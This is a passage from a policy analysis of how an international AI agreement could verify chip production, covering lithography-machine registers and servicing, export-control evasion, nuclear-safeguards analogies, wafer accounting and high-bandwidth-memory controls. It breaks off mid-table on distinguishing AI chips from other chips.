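Immersion DUV machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often carries out on site, even in China, as Fedasiuk and Torres note. Service and upgrades brought ASML €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales. How long a machine would last without this help is uncertain, and the two estimates that follow are not based on real cases. IO+, a Dutch technology news site, reports in *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) that yields in Chinese fabs would decline within 12 to 18 months, but it gives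 no source. Patel and colleagues thought in 2024 that a complete American ban on equipment and service could cripple existing Chinese fabs within six months.

### What one machine could produce

Every wafer has to pass through a lithography machine many times, so the number of machines sets a ceiling on a fab's output:

wafers a month = exposures an hour × hours a month × uptime ÷ exposures per wafer

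good dies a month = wafers a month × good dies per wafer

Here an exposure means one pass of a whole wafer through the machine, and the calculation again uses 60 large dies per wafer. ASML's executives told investors that its newest standard EUV model can process 220 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the previous one, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. Industry insiders put the usual yield at about 80 percent, and at 40 percent for advanced chips made with DUV machines alone, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. The first column below uses the faster machine and the 80 percent yield, and the second uses the slower machine and the 40 percent yield.

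| | Newest machine, normal yield | Older machine, poor yield |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures an hour | 220 | 160 |
| Hours a month | 730 | 730 |
| Uptime (assumed) | 80% | 60% |
| EUV exposures per wafer (assumed) | 15 | 25 |
| Good dies per wafer | 48 | 24 |
| **Wafers a month** | **about 8,600** | **about 2,800** |
| **Good dies a month** | **about 411,000** | **about 67,000** |

The uptime and the number of exposures are assumptions. TSMC does not publish how many layers it prints with EUV, but outside estimates are about 14 for its five-nanometre process and about 25 for an early version of its three-nanometre process.

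A single EUV machine could thus support about 800,000 to 4.9 million good dies a year. This assumes that every other machine on the line keeps up, including the DUV machines that print the remaining layers, and that the fab spends no machine time on trial wafers. It also assumes enough high-bandwidth memory and packaging to turn the dies into usable chips. A secret line would probably fall well short of the ceiling. Even so, a register of EUV machines would have to be almost perfect, because one missing machine could matter.

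Counting DUV machines gives a looser limit. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese firms bought about 90 immersion machines in 2024 alone, each capable of at most 2.4 million passes a year, and conclude that these could support several million wafers of seven-nanometre chips. That conclusion seems high. They say that such a chip has more than 80 lithography steps and that a DUV-only fab must expose about a dozen of its layers two to four times. If 12 of 80 layers needed four exposures and immersion machines printed every layer, each wafer would need 116 passes. The 90 machines could then process at most 1.9 million wafers a year, even running nonstop. They could support several million only if simpler machines printed many of the layers.

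Huawei needs far fewer machines than that. Its reported target for 2026 is 1.6 million processor dies. At 60 dies per wafer and a yield of 20 percent, the lowest that Fedasiuk and Torres cite for SMIC's newest process, it would need about 133,000 wafers, or 15.5 million passes. About nine immersion machines running 70 percent of the time could make that many passes. Chinese fabs already have several hundred of these machines, mostly for making ordinary chips, so a small part of the existing fleet could support a large AI programme.

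### The rest of the line

Chipmaking also requires machines other than lithography machines. Most of these also come from a few companies, nearly all American, Japanese or European.

| Machine | What it does | Main makers |
|---|---|---|
| Coater-developer | Spreads the photoresist and develops it after exposure | Tokyo Electron |
| Etcher | Removes the uncovered film | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, AMEC |
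| Deposition machine | Lays down thin films | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, ASM International |
| Ion implanter | Fires ions into the silicon | Applied Materials, Axcelis |
| Inspection and measurement tools | Find faults and check dimensions | KLA, Applied Materials, Hitachi High-Tech |
| Mask writer | Draws the pattern on each mask | IMS Nanofabrication, NuFlare |
| Hybrid bonder | Joins dies or wafers in advanced packages | BE Semiconductor, EV Group |

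Chipmaking machines vary in how easily a state could replace them. If American companies stopped selling China etchers for relatively simple work, the Shanghai company AMEC would probably take over those sales, according to Patel and colleagues. Tracking such machines would give only weak assurance, because a state could build more at home. Coater-developers for EUV lines are better to track, since nearly all of them come from Tokyo Electron and each one stands next to a lithography machine. A fab that ordered one without declaring an EUV machine would need to explain the order.

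*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) compares controls on lithography alone with controls on all the machines that only the United States and its allies can supply. It recommends denying China advanced equipment, especially EUV and immersion DUV machines, along with masks and photoresists. A ban that covers several types of machine is harder to work around, but each extra type adds to the verifier's work. A practical register might track every advanced lithography machine closely and check sales records of the other machines for inconsistencies.

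Packaging machines may also be worth recording. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging of AI processors, and *How to Catch a GPU* finds no alternative at a comparable scale or yield. A state with a secret fab would have to build its own advanced packaging capacity too.

### How a machine register would work

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) comes close to proposing such a register. It sorts controlled equipment into tiers, with EUV machines, ion implanters and inspection tools in the first. It proposes barcodes or radio tags on physical parts, audits of suppliers and inspections of fabs. If a company made an undeclared transfer or its inventory did not match the records, the regulator could deny it further parts or seek sanctions. Scher and Thiergart propose similar records for chips and their components, with inventory audits at the fabs. A register based on these ideas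 could track a lithography machine from manufacture to disposal.

The entry would start with the machine's serial number and model, which the maker would report along with the serial numbers of the parts that are hardest to replace, such as the projection optics and the light source. Otherwise an owner could strip a registered machine for parts to build or repair an unregistered one.

Before shipping a machine, the maker would name the buyer and the exact address, and an international body would have to approve the sale. Seals on the containers would help show that nobody had diverted them on the way. When the machine arrived, the maker's engineers would record where on the floor they installed it and when it first worked, and a visiting inspector could confirm this.

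On later visits, inspectors would check that the machine was still there. An owner would probably need weeks or months to dismantle a large machine, move it and adjust it again, so an inspector who came once a month would have a good chance of noticing the move. A tag on the outside would be poor evidence, because the owner could move the tag to an empty casing. It would be better to compare the serial numbers of several internal parts and watch the machine expose a wafer.

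The service log would show how much the machine had been used. Lithography machines record how many wafers they process, and some of their parts wear out with use. If a fab reported that a machine was idle half the time but ordered replacement parts as often as a busy machine would need them, inspectors could ask why. The log should also record upgrades, because replacing a machine that processes 160 wafers per hour with one that processes 220 would increase capacity by 38 percent without changing the number of machines.

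When an owner sold a machine, its entry in the register would have to be updated. Reuters reports that banks regularly auction old chipmaking equipment, and its journalists found listings for older ASML lithography machines on a Chinese auction site as recently as October 2025. If a fab went bankrupt, its machines could go to several different buyers who had never dealt with the register.

A machine's entry in the register should not end when its owner declares it scrap. Chinese engineers have salvaged parts from old ASML machines to build their own. Inspectors would need to see the optics and the light source destroyed, or keep those parts on the register. If an agreement closed a whole fab, inspectors would face the same choice for every important machine in it.

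Machines already in use are the hardest to account for. Hindustan Times reports an estimate of at least 340 DUV machines in Chinese fabs, more than double the number at the end of 2023. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) puts the number running at more than 300. ASML must have far better figures for its own sales, but it may not know where every resold machine ended up. At the start of an agreement, owners would declare their machines, and inspectors would compare the declarations with the makers' records and investigate every discrepancy. A machine missed in this first count might stay hidden for years.

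### Whether ASML can switch machines off

In May 2024, Bloomberg cited anonymous sources who said ASML could remotely disable the EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded, using a forced shut-off that would act as a kill switch (carried by the Bangkok Post as *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*). ASML declined to comment when TNW (2024) asked about it. TNW thought such a switch likely because ASML says its software controls all of its lithography machines, but this shows only that a switch is possible.

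The two articles also differ slightly on how the shutdown would work. Bangkok Post describes a remote command, while TNW mentions the software updates that ASML supplies during maintenance. An owner could refuse an update, and an army that captured a fab could cut its network connection before a command arrived. Even then, the army might be unable to run the machines for long without parts and expert help.

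Even a reliable switch for stopping a machine would do little for verification, because other states would still have to trust ASML and the Dutch government to use it and not to reverse the shutdown. An inspector can confirm more by seeing that an essential part has been removed or sealed.

### What export controls have shown

Export controls are the closest thing to a test of machine tracking, though they restrict only the sellers. The Dutch government has barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, and ASML told Reuters that no customer there has ever received one. The ban on complete machines seems to have held for seven years because there was only one seller to monitor.

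DUV controls came later and in stages. The United States imposed its own controls in October 2022 and reached an informal understanding with Japan and the Netherlands in January 2023, but the Dutch did not extend their rules to more models of immersion machine until September 2024. Chinese firms stocked up in the meantime. Their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times. IO+ reports, again without giving a source, that two memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, have stored enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. States could stock up in the same way during long public negotiations over an AI agreement. A freeze on transfers would therefore have to begin before the rest of the agreement took effect.

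Chinese firms then used DUV machines to make chips that the controls were meant to prevent. SMIC was selling seven-nanometre chips by 2022, and Fedasiuk and Torres report that it is developing a five-nanometre process that would cost 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's. This approach may be reaching its limit. David Dai of the brokerage Bernstein told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers cannot make their circuits any smaller with the tools they have. Fedasiuk and Torres put China's current output at only 1 to 2 percent of the US-led industry's capacity. The controls have made advanced production expensive and limited its volume, but they have not stopped it.

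Some of the rules relied on buyers to declare how they would use a machine, and such a declaration allowed one of SMIC's two connected buildings to import advanced tools. Patel and colleagues add that a buyer could have a tool delivered to a warehouse and later move it to any fab. They also describe how CXMT escaped the original controls, which had covered its memory process, after the United States changed how it measured such processes. CXMT also renamed the process from 17 or 18.5 nanometres to 19. Patel and colleagues conclude that a seller should treat all the fabs in a country as interchangeable once a machine has arrived. An agreement with inspections could do better, because inspectors could check whether the machine is at its declared address. It could also base its limits on measurable properties of the machine, such as wavelength and alignment accuracy, as Fedasiuk and Torres recommend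 for export controls.

The United States also changed its rules for foreign companies with fabs in China. Its Validated End-User programme had let a few of them bring in most American equipment without individual licences. In August 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole* (2025) announced the end of this exemption and gave the companies 120 days to obtain licences. The government said it would let them operate their existing fabs but not expand or upgrade them. TSMC announced an annual licence for its Nanjing fab at the start of 2026, and Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly received similar approvals for the year. An agreement that capped production might need the same distinction between maintaining a fab and expanding it, which is hard to apply when a fab replaces a worn-out machine with a faster one.

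In 2026, the debate turned to servicing. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April, would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to all of China, and its original version aimed to end servicing of machines already there. The bill also names SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei and covers all their subsidiaries and affiliates, which would include any new shell companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. In November, the Dutch government called the bill's reach beyond American territory unacceptable, IO+ reports, and ASML's finance chief warned that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 percent.

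Congressional leaders later agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence legislation, but with a weaker provision. Companies would need American permission to service restricted machines, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. As of early December, the defence legislation had not yet passed.

Limiting the servicing of chipmaking machines may be better for verification than banning it completely. Engineers who visit a Chinese fab twice a year can see which machines are there and how much they have run, and a complete ban would end those visits. An agreement could make continued servicing depend on access to the machine and its log, so that an owner who refused would slowly lose production. This threat would be less effective if Chinese technicians learned to service the machines themselves.

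### China's own lithography machines

China's progress towards building its own machines threatens any register that relies on ASML. In December 2025, Reuters reported that scientists in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. These claims come from two anonymous sources, and the Chinese government did not comment.

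The team relied on former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names. It took parts from older ASML machines, bought other parts second-hand and sometimes used intermediary companies to hide the buyer. Its main difficulty has been the optics. The German company Carl Zeiss, which supplies ASML, needs months to make the mirrors for a single machine. ASML took 18 years to get from a working prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019, although the Chinese team can learn from an existing machine.

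Chinese DUV machines are further along in development. In late July 2026, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* reported that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had delivered its first five immersion machines for testing in fabs. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* reported that the company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The article's source said the machines were still far from matching ASML's. Aishengna has no website and has published nothing about its work.

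Twenty machines a year would be far fewer than ASML's 131, but more than the nine in the calculation above. If they eventually performed as well as ASML's, one year's production could support an AI programme of the size Huawei plans. A register would therefore need inspectors to count machines as they left the factories of Aishengna and any similar company. The Shenzhen project suggests that a state could also try to build machines in secret, though the public learned of that project within a year of the prototype's completion.

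### Whether controls speed up substitution

Many critics argue that export controls push China to build what it can no longer buy. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to Hindustan Times. A pseudonymous lithography specialist told the newspaper that if ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, the work would probably pass to Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local staff, dismantle the machines and use their data. Lost sales would also leave Western toolmakers with less money for research.

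Khan's figures from 2021 lend this some support. Fabs received 65 percent of an initial $12.7 billion in Chinese chip subsidies, while equipment and materials received only 8 percent. China seems to have been content to buy most of its machines abroad before the broad controls of 2022. However, the recruitment drive that brought ASML's engineers to Shenzhen began in 2019, the year the Dutch blocked EUV sales, so at least part of the effort predates those controls.

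Patel and colleagues reply that Chinese toolmakers will displace foreign ones whatever the West does, because the government subsidises them and presses fabs to buy from them. They say continued foreign sales may even speed this up. Chinese fabs often put a local machine beside a foreign one, run the same experiments on both, and use the results to improve the local machine.

Controls probably both made China more determined to replace foreign machines and denied it examples to copy. The evidence does not separate these two effects, and their balance may differ between machines. Banning simple etchers achieves little because Chinese firms can already make them. The ban on EUV machines has delayed China by at least seven years, and at the end of 2025 China still lacked the optics for a good copy.

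In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments should keep the supply chain concentrated, because a few suppliers are easier to monitor than many. At a minimum, he would keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that seem unlikely to accept later verification. But if controls lead China to create a second supply chain, they may destroy that concentration. An agreement might weaken the incentive to build a second chain by letting members buy machines under supervision. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, non-members would face a presumption of refusal for AI chipmaking equipment, and could get equipment for other advanced chips only with the technical body's authorisation.

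### Nuclear suppliers and Iran's centrifuges

Nuclear exporters have faced similar problems for half a century. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, several of them formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members keep common lists of goods that require export licences and tell one another when they refuse a sale. The first list covered items designed for nuclear use. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991, the group added machine tools, special metals and other goods that also have civilian uses. The group now has 48 members, including the United States and China, but its guidelines are not legally binding.

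These controls made secret programmes slower and more costly, but determined buyers evaded them. A smuggling network led by a Pakistani engineer supplied Libya with centrifuge parts, some of them from a factory in Malaysia, until Western governments intercepted a shipment in 2003. Whole lithography machines would be much harder to smuggle, but their parts are easier, as the Shenzhen prototype shows.

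The 2015 nuclear deal let Iran legally buy items on the suppliers' lists for its civil nuclear programme or other civilian uses, even though it was under suspicion. Each sale needed approval from the United Nations Security Council, after a working group of the deal's members had reviewed the request. The IAEA could check where Iran used specifically nuclear items, and the exporting state could check the rest. Any purchase made outside this process was a violation, so nobody had to prove what the buyer intended. The same rule would help with chipmaking machines, because they can make phone processors as easily as AI chips.

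Iran also had to declare its stock of rotor tubes and bellows, the thin-walled parts that spin inside a centrifuge, and let the IAEA monitor their production for 20 years. The supply of these parts limited how many centrifuges Iran could build. Inspectors counted and numbered the existing parts, and Iran declared the machines that could make more. The obvious counterparts in lithography machines are the projection optics and the light sources. Monitoring the few workshops able to make them might reveal a secret machine before anyone assembled it.

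The Iranian register lasted only as long as Iran cooperated. The United States left the deal in 2018. From February 2021, Iran withheld the IAEA's camera recordings, and in June 2022 it removed many of the cameras. The agency later reported that it had lost track of the production and stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and could not fully reconstruct what had happened during the gap. Scher and Thiergart raise the same problem for AI, warning that shared export controls are hard to make robust against a country that later decides to break the agreement. Inspectors who returned to a fab after such a gap could find and recount its 180-ton machines fairly quickly, but would have much more trouble establishing whether the state had built others elsewhere in the meantime.

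## Accounting for wafers, chemicals and memory

A register of lithography machines would not show what a fab made with them. Inspectors can learn more by tracking what the fab buys. It uses silicon wafers, photoresist, gases and acids every day, and each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An agreement could cut off these supplies, or let inspectors count them and look for discrepancies. No inspectorate seems to have counted wafers under an agreement, so the evidence comes from export controls, a trade dispute between Japan and South Korea, and nuclear accountancy.

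### What a fab uses up

Cutting off supply works best for an input that few companies make, that spoils quickly and that is used only for advanced chips. If ordinary factories need the same input, cutting it off would hurt them too, so counting it makes more sense. The storage times below are typical but approximate, and they depend on handling.

| Input | Who supplies it | How long it keeps | Specific to advanced chips? | Better to |
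|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wafers | Five companies make most 300 mm wafers, but Chinese output is growing | A year or more in sealed boxes | No | Count |
| EUV photoresist | A few companies, mostly Japanese | Months, refrigerated | Yes | Cut off |
| DUV photoresist | Mostly Japanese companies | Months, refrigerated | Partly | Count |
| Masks | Leading fabs make many of their own | Years | Each fits one chip design | Count |
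| Special gases | Several companies for most gases | Often a year or more | Mostly no | Count |
| Acids | Many companies, but fewer at the highest purity | Months | No | Count |
| HBM | Almost entirely three companies | Years, if dry | Yes, mostly AI chips | Cut off, or count every stack |

EUV photoresist comes closest to the ideal chemical for a cut-off. Khan compares photoresist to printer ink, because a fab must keep replacing it, and suggests that losing access could make China's existing advanced fabs lose capacity faster. But a small secret line would not need much. If each exposure used three millilitres and each wafer had 15 EUV exposures, a line making 1,000 wafers a month would need 45 litres a month, which a smuggler could carry in a car.

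Masks last much longer. One set can print many thousands of wafers, so a ban on new masks would not stop a design already in production. Each mask belongs to a single design, as Khan notes, so inspectors can tell from the masks in a fab's store what it is equipped to print.

Gases and acids give weaker evidence, since many kinds of factory use them. Cutting off their supply is also a poor way to stop chip production. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Ukrainian companies supplied about half of the world's chip-grade neon, which DUV lasers need. The two main producers stopped work after the invasion and prices soared, but chipmakers used their stocks and found other suppliers, and no major fab reported a stoppage.

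### When Japan restricted South Korea's supplies

On 1 July 2019, Japan announced that its exporters would need a separate licence for each shipment of three materials to South Korea: advanced photoresists, chiefly for EUV; hydrogen fluoride, which fabs use for etching and cleaning; and fluorinated polyimide, a film for display screens. The rule took effect three days later, and each review could take about 90 days. Japan cited security concerns about South Korea's own export controls, but many observers saw the rule as retaliation for South Korean court rulings on wartime forced labour. At the time, Japan supplied about 90% of South Korea's imports of the resists and the film, and a little under half of its hydrogen fluoride.

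Chip production continued, and neither Samsung nor SK Hynix reported halting a line. The value of South Korea's chip exports fell sharply that year, but mainly because memory prices had been dropping since late 2018. Japan approved a first shipment of photoresist in August. Its hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea fell to zero that month and then resumed at a much lower level. The chipmakers drew on their stocks, and Samsung reportedly bought EUV resist from a Belgian joint venture of the Japanese company JSR.

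Substitutes for hydrogen fluoride appeared within months. LG Display had stopped relying on the Japanese product by about October 2019. The South Korean company Soulbrain expanded its output of high-purity acid by January 2020, and SK Materials began mass production of the high-purity gas that summer. South Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan fell by more than 80% between 2018 and 2020. Substitutes for EUV resist took much longer. A version from South Korea's Dongjin Semichem passed Samsung's tests only in late 2021, and Japanese companies still supplied most of the market when Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023.

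This was a mild test, because Japan delayed shipments but never imposed a full embargo, and South Korea had a capable chemical industry and friendly suppliers elsewhere. A target would have a harder time if every supplier refused at once. Even so, the difference between the acid and the resist suggests that cutting off acid would probably delay the target by a few months, while cutting off EUV resist might delay it by two years or more, minus the time covered by any usable resist in storage.

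### How nuclear accountancy works

If an agreement lets a fab keep running, its supplies must continue, and inspectors have to check where they go. Nuclear inspectors have done this with uranium and plutonium for decades. The operator of a plant keeps accounts for a set period, and the inspectors verify them. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines the result as follows:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts and other increases − shipments and other decreases − closing stock

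The first three terms give the stock expected from the records, and the last is the stock actually found. If a plant handles countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the result should be zero, and any other figure calls for an investigation. If it handles powders, liquids or gases, a small difference is normal, because no measurement is exact and some material stays in pipes and filters. Inspectors therefore compare the difference with the expected error. The glossary gives its standard deviation as 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment, 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing, 4 percent for stored scrap and 25 percent for stored waste.

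An uncertainty of one percent would amount to 80 kilograms a year at a plant that separated 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly the design capacity of Japan's plant at Rokkasho. The IAEA treats eight kilograms as a "significant quantity". An older IAEA glossary on the website of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount with which someone might be able to make a bomb. It also defines a detection time, the longest that may pass between a diversion and its discovery. Fab inspectors would likewise need to know how many missing chips matter and how soon someone must notice that they are missing.

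### A month's accounts for a fab

A hypothetical fab starts 50,000 wafers a month, and each spends about three months on the line, so roughly 150,000 are in process at any time. The fab also has 30,000 blank wafers in storage. It scraps wafers that break or fail a test during processing.

| | Wafers |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 180,000 |
| Plus blank wafers received | 50,000 |
| Minus finished wafers shipped | 47,000 |
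| Minus wafers recorded as scrap | 2,500 |
| **Stock according to the books** | **180,500** |
| Minus closing stock counted | 180,000 |
| **Wafers unaccounted for** | **500** |

If the scrap consists partly of fragments, inspectors might be able to establish its amount only to within 1 percent of the month's 50,000 wafers, or 500 wafers. The missing 500 could then be an ordinary measurement error. At the normal yield that industry insiders gave Hindustan Times, each wafer holds 48 good dies, so the missing wafers could contain 24,000 good AI processor dies. A state diverting 500 wafers a month would collect 100,000 dies in a little over four months, about as many AI chips as xAI's Colossus had when it opened in 2024. At the 40 percent yield of advanced DUV-only production, the missing wafers would hold 12,000 good dies.

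Inspectors would be more likely to detect a diversion if they added up the monthly gaps. If the 500 wafers are one standard deviation and inspectors accept a false alarm 5 percent of the time, they would investigate a monthly gap of more than about 820 wafers, and would catch a diversion of 500 only about a quarter of the time. After a year at 500 wafers a month, the fab would be missing 6,000. Random errors partly cancel out, so the uncertainty would grow only to about 1,730 wafers (500 times the square root of 12). The chance of an alarm would then be about 97 percent, but the state would already have 288,000 dies.

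To hide a diversion, a careful operator would record the missing wafers as scrap. If it diverted 500 good wafers a month and reported 3,000 scrapped instead of 2,500, the books would balance every month. Adding up the months would not expose the diversion, because each month's false entry would account for that month's missing wafers, so inspectors have to check the scrap itself.

### Serial numbers and lot records

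Wafers are much easier to account for than uranium powder because inspectors can count them and tell them apart. The wafer maker normally laser-engraves a code on each 300-millimetre wafer. Inside the fab, wafers travel in closed carriers that hold up to 25, so the missing 500 wafers would fill 20 carriers. A computer records which machine processed each group of wafers, or lot, and when.

An agreement could require the fab to keep every scrapped wafer, or the fragment with its code, in a sealed container until inspectors had read the code and watched the wafer being crushed. If inspectors could not identify 1 in every 50 scrapped wafers, the monthly uncertainty would fall from 500 wafers to 50, or about 2,400 good dies. Inspectors could also check the stock by sampling. If 500 of the 180,000 wafers on the books were missing, a random check of about 1,100 entries would have a 95 percent chance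 of finding at least one missing wafer.

The computer records belong to the fab, which could falsify them, so inspectors would need to compare them with outside records, starting with the wafer maker's delivery records. The IAEA similarly compares the sender's and receiver's figures for a shipment. If the component records that Scher and Thiergart propose were extended to wafers, they would link each blank wafer to the dies that a packaging plant later received. Anyone cheating would then have to falsify the records of several companies, perhaps in different countries.

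Accounting also cannot detect a wafer that was never recorded. A fab could buy unregistered wafers, or polish and reuse the test wafers that engineers use to check their machines, and run them between declared lots. Nuclear inspectors worry that an enrichment plant could similarly process undeclared uranium. The extra wafers would still use machine time, so the exposure counts in the lithography machines could reveal them.

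Wafers are in some ways harder to account for than uranium. Nuclear material emits radiation, and the IAEA can install detectors that register it passing through a gateway, but a silicon wafer emits none. Blank wafers are also ordinary goods, and the world's fabs use several million of the 300-millimetre size every month. The accounts should be strictest at the end of the production line, because losing 500 finished wafers of AI processors would matter at once, while losing 500 blanks would matter little unless the state had another fab to process them.

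### Controls on high-bandwidth memory

A diverted processor die still needs memory. The H200, for example, has one large processor die and six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), each with eight memory dies. A state that diverted 24,000 such processors a month would need 144,000 stacks, or about 1.15 million memory dies. If a memory wafer held 500 dies and 70 percent of them worked, the state would need about 3,300 memory wafers a month, more than six times the number of wafers needed for the processor dies.

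The United States has controlled exports of HBM separately since December 2024. The stated reason was that Chinese AI chips depended on imported HBM (Federal Register, 2024). The rule covers any stack that can transfer more than two gigabytes a second per square millimetre of its area, which every HBM stack then in production exceeded. HBM3E, a recent generation, reaches 1,228 gigabytes a second on about 120 square millimetres, or roughly ten per square millimetre. A limit on each stack's total speed would have let buyers avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks.

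Exports of high-bandwidth memory to China need a licence. Officials presume they should refuse it if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, and grant it if both are based outside China and the other restricted countries, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lets companies from the United States and certain allied countries ship some stacks with less than 3.3 gigabytes a second of bandwidth per square millimetre without a licence.

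The 2024 rule does not cover HBM that is already in a package with a processor, because other controls apply to the finished chip. This may have created a loophole, because a buyer could import a package whose processor is weak enough to escape those controls and then remove the memory. *HBM smuggling* (Stan 2026) relays a report by The Information that smugglers use Hong Kong and decoy processors to bring HBM into China. Huawei has reportedly told some customers to find their own HBM.

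The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to AI chips did not close this gap directly, because its new restrictions on data centres leave out separate HBM stacks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). However, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that fabs and packaging companies anywhere in the world now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer has approved or authorised status. An inspectorate could also use packaging companies as a checkpoint, since they join memory to processors.

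The controls do seem to hurt. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller Chinese companies had raised their AI chip prices, with Huawei's newest chips going up 20 to 50 percent in two months. Chinese buyers were paying several times the foreign price for HBM on the grey market, according to The Standard's version of the report, *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. But HBM was scarce worldwide, so the controls explain only part of the increase.

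### How far Chinese memory makers have come

CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, is close to producing HBM3E. In October 2026, two anonymous sources told Reuters that it had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers, and one expected limited production within two months. Only 20 to 30 percent of its chips were usable, against about 70 percent at SK Hynix, and in tests they performed closer to HBM3, the previous generation. These details appear in The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. By then, Samsung was selling HBM4, the next generation. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron took essentially all HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to the research firm Counterpoint.

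Memory dies are hard to make, and Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* explains that stacking them with a high yield and removing the heat are also hard. According to the article, mass production could begin in 2027.

Huawei may have another source of HBM. It says its Ascend 950 series uses two proprietary kinds, but it has not disclosed who makes them or where. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei aims to produce about 750,000 of one model, the 950PR, in 2026. If it succeeds, it must have obtained memory for all of them, whether from a Chinese fab, old stocks or smugglers. In late November, TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reported that Huawei would present a design with twice the data-pin density of the Korean companies' current products,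 though a design does not show that Huawei can produce the memory in volume.

### Whether to control memory or wafers

For now, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a better control point than blank wafers. Wafers go into every kind of chip, so cutting off their supply would halt production of phones and cars as well as AI chips. HBM goes mostly into AI chips, three companies make almost all of it, and each AI processor needs a large and predictable amount. If a packaging plant received seven million stacks of HBM and shipped one million H200s, which use six stacks each, inspectors would ask what had happened to the remaining million stacks.

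Inspectors would still need to account for wafers inside declared fabs, because a state could store processor dies until it obtained memory. HBM stacks are small enough to smuggle by the thousand, so each would need a serial number and a record of the processor it was packaged with.

This advantage could shrink. The treaty commentary from If Anyone Builds It warns that large HBM capacity identifies AI chips only under current designs, which will change. The American company Cerebras already sells an AI processor the size of a whole wafer, with its working memory on the same silicon. Such chips have less nearby memory, but a control on HBM would not cover them at all.

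CXMT is the more immediate problem. At a yield of 25 percent, it would need about 9,200 wafers a month to supply memory for the 24,000 diverted processors. That would be expensive, but it is probably a small part of CXMT's output, since the company has a tenth of the world's revenue from ordinary memory. Once CXMT can make HBM reliably, inspectors will need access to Chinese memory fabs in addition to monitoring the three established suppliers.

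## Inspecting fabs that keep running

Inspectors can count wafers and memory to detect whether any are missing, but they can't tell from a count what a fab printed on the remaining wafers. This matters most in a mixed fab, which could make AI chips as well as permitted processors for phones and laptops. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of plants "potentially producing" AI chips as well as those already doing so, so it could cover a fab that makes only phone processors today. Nobody appears to have inspected a fab's products under an international agreement, so the evidence comes from proposals, American export rules, and inspections of chemical and missile plants.

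### Telling AI chips from other chips

No single feature distinguishes AI chips from other processors. Scher and colleagues include neural processing units in their definition, yet most new phones contain a small one. Scher and Thiergart rely on the criteria in American export rules, which are based on a chip's performance, its performance for its size, and whether its maker markets it for data centres.

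Under the rules, a chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Its performance density is that total divided by the die's area in square millimetres. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), the rules apply to a chip with a total of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. They also apply to some less dense chips, such as those with a total of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6. The table gives both measures for four chips, using published specifications and common estimates of die area.

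| Chip | Die area (mm²) | Total performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A17 Pro, a phone processor (neural unit only) | 104 | 280 | 2.7 |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090, a gaming chip | 750 | 6,700 | 8.9 |
| NVIDIA H20, an AI chip for the Chinese market | 814 | 2,370 | 2.9 |
| NVIDIA H100, an AI chip | 814 | 15,800 | 19.4 |

The phone processor is easy to tell from the H100, but the gaming chip scores almost three times as high as the H20. NVIDIA designed the H20 to stay just under the limit of 2,400, although it exchanges data with its memory faster than the H100 does. The US government closed this gap in 2025 by requiring a separate licence.

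NVIDIA had done something similar before, when the first American rule, from October 2022, covered only chips that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, which were basically identical to its restricted chips but had slower connections. An inspector looking at the dies could not have told the two versions apart. Inspectors should therefore judge a die by what it could do with every circuit switched on, whatever settings the maker sells it with.

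Inspectors could look for several physical signs, but a redesign could weaken each of them.

| What inspectors check | Sign of an AI chip | What a redesign could do |
|---|---|---|
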